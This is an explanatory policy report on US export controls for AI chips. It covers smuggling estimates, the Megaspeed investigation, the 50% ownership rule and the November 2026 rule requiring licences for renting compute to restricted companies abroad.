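Whether a seller needs a licence depends on the item, the destination and the buyer. Until November 2026, sellers generally didn't need one to ship H100s to Malaysia, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Whether a $100 million sale needed a licence could therefore depend on who owned the buyer, which no official had to check beforehand. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that in mid-November the Commerce Department asked data-centre operators in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to obtain licences before exporting advanced chips.

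After delivery, an official may visit to confirm that the servers are where the paperwork puts them, which BIS calls an end-use check.

### When a seller counts as knowing

The export regulations define "knowledge" more broadly than everyday speech does. A seller knows something if it is certain of it or aware of a high probability that it is true. Investigators can infer that awareness if the seller consciously disregards facts or wilfully avoids learning them. If an engineer notes that the Malaysian building has only 1 megawatt of power and a sales manager deletes the line, the company probably "knows" that most of the servers are going elsewhere. Telling the engineer not to visit wouldn't protect the company either, because that would be wilful avoidance.

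This standard matters because some export rules apply only to a seller who knows about a forbidden use, while others impose strict liability, which applies whatever the seller knew. Mondaq's *Ignorance Is Not Bliss* (2026) describes strict liability under BIS's ownership rule, where a lack of knowledge may reduce the penalty but is not a complete defence.

Exporters face different incentives from banks. A bank that suspects a customer files a report, so banks file millions of reports. An exporter with an unresolved red flag has to investigate, refuse the sale or apply for a licence. If it refuses, it generally has no duty to tell anyone, and the buyer can try another seller.

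Customer screening can fail when the staff who know a customer's identity work in a different office from the staff who screen it, as happened at Cadence Design Systems, a Californian maker of chip-design tools. In July 2025, Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million. According to the Justice Department, it had kept selling to China's National University of Defense Technology, a military university, under the name Central South CAD Center after the university was added to the Entity List in February 2015. In May 2015, the head of sales at Cadence's Chinese subsidiary told colleagues to use that name in English and to write the university's name only in Chinese characters.

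The name check correctly found no match, because nobody had listed a Central South CAD Center. The control failed at the next step, when employees who knew who the customer was concealed it from the compliance staff. A better database would have done little to prevent that. Comparing the delivery and installation addresses with those of listed institutions might have helped, since the sales staff could change the customer's name more easily than the place where engineers set up the equipment.

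The penalty was a moderate deterrent. The $140 million equaled about eleven days of sales, based on Cadence's 2024 revenue of about $4.6 billion, and it came ten years after the university went on the list.

### Why a list of names fails, and the 50 per cent rule

Registering a company can take days, but getting the committee to list it takes far longer. BIS put Corad Technology, a firm with a Hong Kong address, on the Entity List in August 2019. It added three Corad affiliates, in China, Singapore and Japan, only in November 2021, according to the Federal Register (2021). For those 27 months, an exporter could screen any of the three against the Entity List and find no match. BIS was still listing affiliates individually in September 2025, when it named seven affiliates of the chip maker Fudan Microelectronics in the Federal Register (2025).

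Some buyers systematically use front companies and purchasing agents. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reports that BIS was still listing those used by the Pakistani Advanced Engineering Research Organization ten years after listing the organisation itself. The organisation had bought goods for the agency that oversees Pakistan's cruise-missile and drone programmes.

BIS wrote in the Federal Register that listed parties could create new foreign companies to deceive exporters, and that this risk remained however many affiliates it listed. It therefore changed its approach in the affiliates rule of September 2025, which based the restrictions on ownership. Under the rule, a foreign company owned 50% or more by listed parties is subject to the same restrictions as they are, even if it is not on any list itself.

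National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that the rule adds listed companies' shares together, so it covers a buyer owned 30% by one listed company and 20% by another. Coverage also passes down a chain of ownership. Suppose a listed company owns 50% of a holding company, which owns 50% of the buyer. The listed company's economic share of the buyer is only 25%, but the rule covers the holding company and therefore the buyer too. If several listed owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply, even if the owner subject to them has a smaller stake.

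The rule is also easy to avoid. It counts ownership, not control, so it doesn't cover a company in which a listed company holds 49% of the shares and the right to appoint the whole board. It doesn't cover companies formed in the United States. A listed company can also avoid the rule by using an alias, such as Central South CAD Center, or by having a friendly businessman hold the shares in his own name, unless the exporter discovers the connection.

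BIS added a new warning sign, Red Flag 29, for exporters that know a listed party owns some of the buyer but not how much. The exporter must find out the share or apply for a licence, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). This closes a gap found in the bank procedure, where customers can generally state their own ownership split. But the flag does not apply if the exporter never learns of the listed shareholder.

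There has been little chance to see whether the rule works, because BIS suspended it on 10 November 2025, about six weeks after publishing it. The suspension was part of a trade truce in which China suspended its export restrictions on rare-earth minerals. It was set to last a year, but BIS then extended it through 10 January 2027 without changing the rule's text, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). As of December 2026, the rule is due to return in January unless BIS acts again. Whether it does will depend at least as much on the truce as on the rule's merits.

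Diplomacy has also affected who is on the list. BIS added no names between October 2025 and 23 November 2026. Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) that the administration had held off listing the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks, to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. An exporter who checked those companies against the list would not have learned of the officials' concerns.

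### Who checks after the goods arrive

In recent years BIS has made somewhat over a thousand end-use checks annually, with about a dozen export control officers posted abroad. If those officers made every visit themselves, each would make 80 or 90 a year. The checks cover all countries and all controlled goods, including machine tools and aircraft parts as well as chips, and a visit to a data centre with 4,000 GPUs would count as one check.

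BIS is also short of money. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts BIS's whole budget at $191 million. It estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while BIS had roughly $55 million a year to enforce export controls.

Inspections can also fail even when they are carried out. In written testimony to the House science committee in 2025, the policy analyst Gregory Allen cited an investigation by *The Information*, which reported that smugglers who heard an inspection was coming copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and put them on other machines. An inspector who only compares serial numbers with an invoice will not notice the swap. To detect it, the inspector would have to arrive without notice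 or run a test that only the genuine chip can pass.

Unannounced inspections are hard to carry out in another country. American officials have no general right to enter a data centre in Singapore, for example, and they inspected Megaspeed there in 2025 with the help of Singapore's police.

### Megaspeed: what officials have established

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, has tested nearly all of these checks. It emerged in 2023 from 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm with state investors, which had created an offshore unit in Singapore. Shilov, in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, summarises a New York Times investigation from October 2025, which alleged that the company spent about $2 billion on Nvidia chips and either made them available to Chinese customers or sent them on to China. Nvidia denied at the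 time that Megaspeed had ties to China. Such ties mattered legally because, under the rule on ultimate parents, the sales needed licences if Megaspeed's final owner had its headquarters in China.

The US Commerce and Justice Departments confirmed the main steps of their Megaspeed investigation in a joint statement, according to Khaleej Times' *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports following Nvidia scandal* (2026), an AFP report. Commerce began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list, and federal agents inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, its chief executive at the time. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

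The case became a scandal in November 2026, when news organisations reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), whom some US officials suspect of spying for China. He resigned on 12 November. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, and hours later the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List.

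No published finding by a court or agency establishes that Megaspeed diverted chips. The committee listed the company because of a "significant risk" of diversion, which it can do without showing that any occurred. News reports most often repeat a figure of about 50,000 missing chips, which is the difference between two counts. Epoch AI quotes reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued servers equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. Chips in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia didn't visit would leave the same gap as smuggled ones, so Epoch's model includes the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none.

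Singapore's police did not find enough evidence of false statements about the server purchases, but they warned Alice Huang for knowingly giving false information that played down her role in Megaspeed. The authorities have barred her from returning. Investigations of Megaspeed and six people continue, according to the Turkish broadcaster NTV's *Nvidia CEO'su istifa etmişti. Megaspeed dosyası kamuoyuna açıldı* (2026), which adds that Reuters could not verify the spying claims. China calls the claims groundless. The US Attorney General said in November that his department had reached no conclusion on whether Huang was a spy, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). Megaspeed says it obeys the law and has hired a US law firm to count its GPUs.

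President Trump said the Attorney General had confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The statement covered only Huang and came while the investigation was open. Trump also told Nvidia to continue its internal review of export compliance. House Democrats are separately asking whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce inquiry, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick is due to testify to the Senate on 17 December.

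In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026) to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Huang said he believed Nvidia had never supplied controlled chips to a buyer it thought was passing them on to China, and never would. Even if that is true, it doesn't answer the legal question, because a seller can "know" something it doesn't believe if it ignored signs that it was highly probable. The relevant evidence is what Nvidia's staff saw and when. CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today* reports Huang's testimony that some Megaspeed employees had not wanted Nvidia's representatives to examine their systems, and that this prompted the ban. Refusing an inspection is a very plain red flag, and Nvidia acted on it. It remains unclear whether earlier signs were just as plain, while Megaspeed was buying billions of dollars' worth of chips. After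 hearing Nvidia's general counsel in private, Representative Brian Mast said the company's controls had probably been those of a video-game chip maker, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), but this is a politician's summary of testimony the public hasn't seen.

The government listed Megaspeed seventeen months after Nvidia banned it. During that time, a server maker or reseller that screened Megaspeed against the Entity List would have found no match, and it could not have checked Nvidia's list, which was private. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce for the delay. An open criminal investigation can be a reason not to list a company, because listing warns the suspect, but federal agents had already been on Megaspeed's premises in June 2025, so a listing after that would have given it little new warning.

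The reach of the Megaspeed listing is disputed. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, points out that it lacks the footnote that usually extends such bans to foreign-made goods containing US technology. According to Gulf News, BIS replied that exporting advanced AI chips to Megaspeed is now unlawful wherever they are made.

### How many chips get through

Nobody counts smuggled chips directly, so researchers start from the cases that have come to light and estimate the rest.

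CNAS estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. The estimate comes from a simulation of two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and re-export them. In the other, a real cloud company acts as a front, buying in bulk and re-exporting part of what it receives. As a check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, with a claimed stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it describes these data as patchy and likely unreliable.

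Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate covers chips smuggled into China through the end of 2025. It counts them in H100-equivalents, with one of Nvidia's newer B200 chips equal to roughly two and a half. Epoch added up the public allegations, which came to about 282,000, and then adjusted for false or exaggerated claims and for undetected smuggling. It also multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by the volume each handles, then combined the two results.

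| Estimate | Period | Unit | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | Chips | 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Zakaria, ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | H100-equivalents | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | H100-equivalents | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Two of the three estimates draw on the third, so they do not independently confirm one another. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, based his figure on CNAS's, and Epoch took part of its grey-market model from CNAS. An error in CNAS's assumptions about sellers would affect all three.

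The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for 252,000 (89%) of the 282,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch found in public allegations. The Supermicro indictment alleges that $2.5 billion of servers went to a front company, but explicitly identifies only $510 million worth as having gone to China. If Megaspeed still has all its chips, the total falls to about 171,000.

Epoch's adjustment for undetected smuggling matters even more. Epoch assumes that journalists and investigators detect between 10% and 80% of diverted chips, with a median of 25%, though a footnote gives the top of that range as 60%. For these rates it draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, since nobody has measured them for chips. If allegations covering 150,000 H100-equivalents are true, the real total is about 188,000 at an 80% detection rate and 1.5 million at 10%.

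The lower bound of 290,000 is also somewhat doubtful. Epoch's two methods separately gave lower bounds of 180,000 and 230,000. The combined bound is higher because Epoch averaged the results, which narrows the range without adding evidence, as Epoch partly acknowledges.

Still, the evidence suggests that more than a small number of chips are being smuggled. CNAS (2023) expected that smugglers could move thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year. One defendant's plea deal covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China, and Singapore has charged three people with fraud over $390 million of server transactions. Huang told the Senate that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China, and said the problem lay with "our customers' customers' customers".

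### Do controls that leak still matter?

People who think the controls leak too much to matter cite Epoch's median estimate as their main evidence. It would make smuggled chips about a third of all the AI computing power in China. New chips also seem to arrive quickly. The Supermicro indictment describes diversions of B200s from April 2025, within months of their release. CNAS quotes several Chinese resellers and start-ups who said getting controlled chips was straightforward. It also cites a Financial Times report from September 2024 that Nvidia's AI chips cost less to rent in China than in the United States. If chips were scarce in China, one would expect them to cost more to rent there.

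The rental price is only limited evidence, because it also depends on demand, electricity and the age of the chips. Sale prices in known cases suggest that smuggling raises the price of chips. A broker whom reporters call Mike sold 4,800 H100s for about $230 million, 28% more than the $180 million the manufacturer would have charged. Another seller, Leslie Zhou, got $103 million for chips worth about $50 million. A laboratory with $1 billion can buy 40,000 chips at $25,000 each, but fewer than 27,000 at a 50% markup, with no warranty and from a supplier who may be arrested.

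Epoch's figures put the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents at 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. That implies a world stock of about 22 million and a Chinese stock of roughly 2 million, or 9% of the total, including the smuggled chips. This share seems low for the second-largest economy, which suggests that the controls have kept many chips out. But nobody knows what China would have bought without the controls, Beijing has itself restricted purchases of some Nvidia chips, and the figure leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

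Based on the evidence so far, I think the controls have some effect. It is harder to tell whether they have enough effect to justify their cost, but better data on three things would do much to answer that question.

End-use checks can't show what share of exported chips has gone missing, because officials choose the suspicious cases, and a high failure rate among those is weak evidence about the rest. Inspectors could estimate the share from a random sample. If they drew 400 servers from export records and could not locate 20 of them, they would estimate that about 5% were missing, with a margin of roughly two percentage points either way. For 4 million chips sold to a region, that would mean between 120,000 and 280,000 missing chips, a much narrower range than any current estimate. The inspectors would need something better than serial-number stickers. CNAS proposes software that lets owners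 prove their chips are not in China, and Nvidia says it has deployed a system called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling.

Another indicator is the monthly gap between the prices of the same chip in Shenzhen and in Singapore. If the gap widens after a major arrest and stays wide, enforcement is making smuggling more expensive. If it closes within weeks, other smugglers have taken over the trade.

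The last is delay, meaning how many months after a chip's release a Chinese laboratory first has enough of them to train a leading model. A few dozen B200s in a Shenzhen shop show that smugglers can get the chip, but not that anyone can assemble 20,000 in one place, which is what matters for training a large model.

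## Checking customers who rent computing power

A Chinese AI developer that could not legally buy advanced chips could instead rent them in Malaysia and send its programs there over the internet. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips in the early 2020s, as the United States tightened exports to China. Smugglers probably moved some of those chips on to China, but data centres also sold computing power to customers there. An inspector checking the chips' locations against the paperwork could have missed these sales, because the chips did not have to leave the data centre.

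Controls on rented compute therefore depend on the operator of the data centre checking its customers.

### From a 2023 proposal to a binding rule

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require compute providers to identify customers who rent more than a certain amount of compute, keep records on them and report the high-risk ones. The government would adjust the threshold over time so that it applied only to developers of the most capable models. They saw two advantages over controls on chip sales. A government could limit how much compute a customer gets, and a provider could suspend access at any time.

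In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a broader version. Its draft rule would have made US cloud providers, and foreign firms that resell their services, verify the identity of every foreign customer. These companies would have collected names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, and identified beneficial owners using the same 25% ownership threshold as American banks. They would also have reported any foreign customer whose computing job could train a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The identity check had no minimum size, so it would have covered a student in Nairobi renting one small server as well as a laboratory renting 10,000 chips.

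The draft rested on two executive orders, one from January 2021 on cyberattacks and one from October 2023 on AI. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final version of either part of the draft.

BIS meanwhile addressed the problem through controls on chips. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) describes a May 2025 policy statement that treated supplying advanced chips to cloud providers as a warning sign of possible military-intelligence or weapons use if those providers train models for companies headquartered in China. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) allowed certain chip exports to China on condition that the recipient checked its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. Neither measure set a general limit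 on how much compute a Chinese company could rent abroad.

### What an operator can tell without reading the customer's data

Customers will not readily let a data centre read their programs, but Heim, Egan and colleagues argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that it often doesn't need to. An operator could estimate whether a job trains a model or runs one, and how much compute it has used, from non-confidential information that providers largely already have.

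Training a large model keeps thousands of chips working in step. Each group of chips processes some of the data, the groups exchange corrections to the model's weights, and the cycle repeats for weeks. The operator would see heavy, regular traffic between servers, little traffic to the internet and a fairly steady power draw. When a model serves the public instead, requests arrive from the internet, the load rises and falls with the time of day, and the servers work in small groups that exchange little data.

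To estimate the amount of compute, the operator multiplies four numbers:

operations = chips × peak speed of one chip × seconds × utilisation

The first three come from the bill and the chip's specifications. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If a customer rents 2,000 H100s for 60 days, the chips would perform about 1.03 × 10^25 operations at full speed. Training rarely gets near full speed because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% utilisation, the total is about 4.1 × 10^24.

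Even an operator that can't measure utilisation knows the job did not exceed the full-speed figure. However, an H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so an operator that doesn't know which format the customer used should double that figure.

Classifying a job as training or serving is less certain than counting. Much recent training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well. While the model is producing answers, the job looks a lot like serving. A customer could also disguise training by adding dummy traffic or breaking the work into irregular bursts, though this would waste some of the compute it was paying for. Heim and colleagues argue that classification is feasible, but an operator would still need to measure how often the method misclassifies real jobs before using it to cut off a customer.

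### What the November 2026 rule requires

The interim final rule that BIS put into force on 19 November 2026 relies mostly on counting. "Interim final" means that the rule already binds companies while BIS collects comments, in this case until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

BIS (2026) describes the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale interprets this unusual attribution as a sign that the government was divided over issuing the rule.

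The rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, when the supplier knows they are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 total processing performance (TPP) of compute to or for companies from restricted countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran, plus Macau.

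A company is restricted if it, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in one of these places. The location of the office that signs the contract doesn't matter, so a Dutch subsidiary of a Shenzhen company is restricted. A Dutch company with Chinese engineers is restricted only if it is working for a restricted company.

The licence requirement also applies after chips are delivered. Suppose an operator in Thailand lawfully imports 2,000 H100s for local customers and a year later offers half of them to a company from Hangzhou. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs authorisation, even though the chips stay where they are. Whoever has the chips must get that authorisation, even if they had no part in the original sale.

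Splitting a customer's order between two buildings doesn't avoid the threshold if they are "linked data centres", meaning that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one whole. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the rule also covers an unrestricted customer that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in that training or merely provides models to such a company. A Singapore firm that rents 1,000 H100s to run a chatbot could create a problem for the data centre it rents from by selling the service to a bank in Shanghai. It is unclear from the law firm's summary whether all 1,000 chips would count, or only the share that serves the bank.

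#### What happens if the data centre won't answer

The new rule adds a presumption to the usual test of what a chip supplier knows. The supplier must ask a foreign data centre how it checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier is presumed to know that the use is restricted, unless it resolves the doubt before shipping.

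Suppose a server maker asks an operator in Johor whether any of its customers have Chinese parent companies, and the operator replies that its customer list is confidential. The server maker can no longer ship the order without a licence or a better answer. Even an operator that has never dealt with BIS therefore has a commercial reason to check its customers, because it needs its next delivery of chips.

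#### The exemption for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply if the data centre provides the compute only for a "commercial recommender system", a tool that ranks or suggests products or content. The supplier must send BIS details of the customer, the amount of compute and the checks performed. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), the exemption is likely to help some social media and online shopping companies.

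The exemption covers only systems designed and used exclusively for recommendations. If a retailer's chips rank shoes by day and train a chatbot at night, they don't qualify. But recommender systems also need training, so an operator can't tell from a training pattern alone which kind of model the customer is training. It would need something more, such as a right to inspect the job or a fixed list of programs that may run on those chips. Katten also points out that the rule's preamble gives operators that serve recommender systems 90 days before they need a licence, which is hard to reconcile with an exemption.

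#### Existing customers

Data centres that already provide "significant" compute to restricted companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says that applying by then isn't enough. The rule doesn't define "significant" for this purpose, though BIS seems to mean the 12 million threshold. BIS will decide applications case by case, and nobody outside the agency yet knows which factors it will weigh or what will happen to operators whose applications are still pending at the deadline.

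#### The older test and the gap at home

An earlier requirement still applies as well. According to WilmerHale, BIS considers that a supplier already needed a licence if a restricted company was the purchaser of the chips, or used more than half of a data centre's compute remotely. The two tests catch different arrangements:

| Data centre's H100s | Rented to one restricted company | Share of capacity | TPP | Test that applies |
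|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 400 | 67% | 6.3 million | More than half |
| 20,000 | 800 | 4% | 12.7 million | More than 12 million |
| 20,000 | 700 | 3.5% | 11.1 million | Neither |

The rule also requires licences for chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips are for. Recipients with a US-headquartered ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports to BIS every month. This exemption doesn't apply to the control on renting, so an American cloud company can receive chips in Johor without a licence but still need one to rent 800 of them to a company from Hangzhou.

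The new control does not appear to cover data centres inside the United States, because chips that stay in the country are not exported. If the same Hangzhou company rents the 800 chips in Virginia, the rule seems not to apply. The 2024 proposal would have made data centres in the United States identify foreign customers.

### What 12 million TPP can do

To calculate TPP, BIS multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For an H100 this is 989 × 16, or 15,824, so it takes 759 H100s to cross the threshold of 12,000,000. Operators usually install H100s in servers of eight, so a customer can rent at most 94 whole servers, or 752 chips, without crossing the threshold.

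To work out how long 758 chips would take to train a large model, we first need their computing speed. At 40% utilisation, they perform 758 × 989 trillion × 0.4, or about 3.0 × 10^17, operations a second. That comes to 2.6 × 10^22 a day.

| Training compute | Why the figure matters | Days on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above it | 386 |
| 10^26 operations | The 2023 US executive order required developers to report models above it | 3,860 (about 10.6 years) |

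If the customer could do all the work in 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, both times would halve. Five years would still be far too long for a model that has to compete with others released every few months.

A developer would need about 32,500 H100s to finish a training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days, which is 43 times the threshold. A run of 10^25 operations would need about 3,250. Either order would cross the threshold, so the rule should catch a restricted company that rents enough chips from a single operator to train a leading model.

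But 758 chips can do a lot of other work. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up a model) for each word fragment of training text. Adapting an existing open-weight model with 70 billion parameters to a new task, using a billion fragments, would take about 4.2 × 10^20 operations. At the same speed, 758 H100s would finish in under 25 minutes. A restricted company can therefore adapt an open-weight model for military use while staying well below the threshold.

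The rule's threshold applies to the computing power a customer can use at one time, not to its total use. A company that rents 2,000 H100s for one day crosses the threshold and performs about 6.8 × 10^22 operations, while one that rents 758 for a year stays below it and performs nearly 140 times as many. None of the law firms' summaries mentions a minimum rental period that would exempt the first company.

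WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low because the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed more than twice as much in small orders. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) gives the earlier allowance as 26,900,000 TPP a year, or 1,700 H100s. The comparison is loose because the earlier figure limited what one recipient could import in a year, while the new one limits what restricted companies can use at once.

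### One restricted customer, or all of them together

The most important practical question about the rule, still unresolved, is whether the 12 million limit applies to each restricted customer separately or to all of an operator's restricted customers combined.

A hypothetical operator, Selat Compute, has 5,000 H100s at two linked sites in Malaysia. It rents 600 chips to the Singapore subsidiary of a Hangzhou company and 200 to an unrelated company from Shenzhen. The first rental amounts to 9.5 million TPP and the second to 3.2 million. Each is below the threshold if BIS counts them separately, but Selat is over it if BIS adds them together, because the total is 12.7 million.

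The law firms describe the rule differently. National Law Review and Katten refer to compute provided to "a company", and Katten advises operators to track compute for each customer group. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, Morrison Foerster and WilmerHale refer to "companies". The plural slightly favours adding up compute across customers, but lawyers often use a plural for a rule that applies to each case separately. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer concludes that the rule doesn't clearly resolve the question, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies raise the aggregation method in their comments to BIS.

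Both readings are defensible. Unrelated companies don't normally pool chips to train one model, so forty Chinese start-ups with 20 H100s each pose much less risk than one company with 800. Counting customers separately would leave those start-ups alone. But it would also benefit a company that rents through several customers if the operator fails to discover that they share an owner. A combined count would include those customers as long as the operator knew that each was restricted.

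Until BIS answers, a careful operator should track both totals and act on the combined one. If BIS later chooses separate counting, Selat will have given up the rent on 42 chips. If Selat instead counts separately and BIS chooses combined counting, Selat may have been using its chips without a required licence for months.

### What the operator does, from first inquiry to change of owner

BIS has not published a form for these checks. The steps below combine the rule's requirements, the law firms' advice and what an investigator would need to see afterwards.

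| When | What the operator does | What the record must show |
|---|---|---|
| First inquiry | Traces the customer's owners to the ultimate parent | Each company in the chain, its owners' shares and who appoints its board; where the top company's managers work; the source and date of each document |
| Before the contract | Asks what the compute is for and who will benefit | A signed statement on training and serving models, the customer's own restricted clients, and any plan to resell |
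| Before access | Adds the customer to the count | Chip model, number and TPP at each site; which sites are linked; totals for the corporate group and for all restricted customers |
| During the contract | Compares permitted access with actual use | The most chips the customer could reach each day, the most it used, and who approved any increase |
| At fixed intervals | Checks ownership again | Date, sources, changes found and the decision taken |
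| Change of owner or use | Recalculates before the change takes effect | Date of notice, date of change, compute before and after, and the licence or reduction that followed |

Ownership is the hardest part of the first check. A share certificate may show that a Singapore fund owns 60% of a customer without showing who controls the fund. The location of a customer's headquarters can also be unclear. A start-up that moves its registered office from Beijing to Singapore, but keeps its managers and most of its staff in Beijing, is arguably still headquartered in Beijing. The operator should record where senior managers actually work, since a registered address is easy to change.

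The signed statement, like the one an exporter collects, is mostly useful afterwards. Katten recommends contracts that ban resale and use by restricted companies, and that let the operator audit, suspend or terminate. It also advises lenders to check export compliance before financing a data centre, so an operator with poor records may struggle to borrow as well as to buy chips.

Selat must decide what "access" means for a customer whose needs vary. Suppose the Hangzhou company's subsidiary pays for 600 chips, but its account settings let it use up to 1,000 when spare chips are available. Even if it has never used more than 600, Selat has arguably given it access to 15.8 million TPP. Setting a hard cap in the software is safer than relying on the bill, and Selat could use a log of changes to the cap to show that nobody had raised it, even briefly.

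A lawful contract can become restricted when the customer's ownership changes. Suppose a robotics company from Seoul rents 1,000 H100s from Selat, and in the seventh month a group headquartered in Shenzhen agrees to buy the company. The chips, the building and the programs will stay the same, but when the sale closes, Selat will be providing 15.8 million TPP to a restricted company. The 90-day period for existing services won't apply, because it covers only services that restricted companies were already receiving before the rule was published.

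Selat therefore needs to know about the sale before it closes. Its contract should require notice of any planned change in control and let it reduce access on the closing date. By that date, it must either obtain a licence or cut the robotics company to 758 chips or fewer. If it has other restricted customers and is following the combined count, it must cut further. If the 800 chips from the earlier example were still rented out, Selat would have to cut off the robotics company entirely.

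The chip supplier also has duties after the sale. If it ships without a licence, it must tell the recipient that a later change to restricted use will need authorisation. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes a continuing duty to monitor, under which a supplier that learns of such a change may have to notify BIS and seek authorisation.

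### Renting below the threshold from several operators

A restricted company can rent 650 H100s from each of five unconnected operators. Each operator provides about 10.3 million TPP and, if it has no other restricted customers, needs no licence. Together the company has 3,250 chips, enough in principle to perform 10^25 operations in 90 days. Each operator can follow the procedure perfectly without noticing a problem. Bank customers can exploit the same weakness by splitting deposits between banks.

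Training one model across all five groups is harder than one would expect from the total. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, has 140 gigabytes of weights, and the groups exchange corrections of about the same size. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, one exchange takes nearly two minutes. If each cycle of computing takes ten seconds, the chips spend more than 90% of their time waiting.

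One way to reduce this problem is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers described in 2023. It has separate groups of chips exchange corrections only once every several hundred cycles. With one exchange every 500 cycles, the same two minutes would add only about 2% to the training time. But the researchers tested it on models far smaller than the leading ones, and a company using it across five commercial operators would also have to cope with differences in equipment and with interruptions. Splitting a 10^25 run this way looks difficult but possible. A 10^26 run in 90 days would need about 43 operators at the limit, which would be much harder to organise and keep secret.

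Other work needs no coordination between sites. A company can run copies of a finished model at ten data centres, sending each user to whichever is free, or use the copies to produce training data for a new model. Ten rentals of 750 chips are about as useful for this work as one rental of 7,500, so the threshold does little to restrict it.

Five data centres may not count as "linked" just because a customer trains one model across them. The definition covers facilities connected so that they operate as a whole, which a customer's own software might not achieve. Even if it did, an operator would have to know about the other four centres.

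BIS could close much of this gap by making operators report smaller rentals. If every foreign operator reported any restricted customer using more than 1.2 million TPP (about 76 H100s), BIS could add up the computing power rented by each ultimate parent company. Five rentals of 650 H100s each would then appear as one total of 51 million TPP. The law firms' summaries of the rule describe no such reports. The reports would work only if operators identified the parent correctly and BIS had the staff to read them. A company could still use front companies, or operators that ignore US rules, to avoid being counted.

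### Whether BIS may control renting at all

Critics of the rule can cite BIS's own advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014, which left renting computing capacity outside its regulations. BIS reasoned, in a passage WilmerHale quotes, that the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. Cloud companies relied on that position when they built their businesses abroad.

BIS's best answer is that the new rule controls chips, not the service of renting them. Export controls have long restricted how goods are used as well as where they go. If the government can require a licence for chips that a buyer will use in a weapons programme, it can presumably require one for chips that a buyer will use to serve restricted companies. This argument works well for new shipments.

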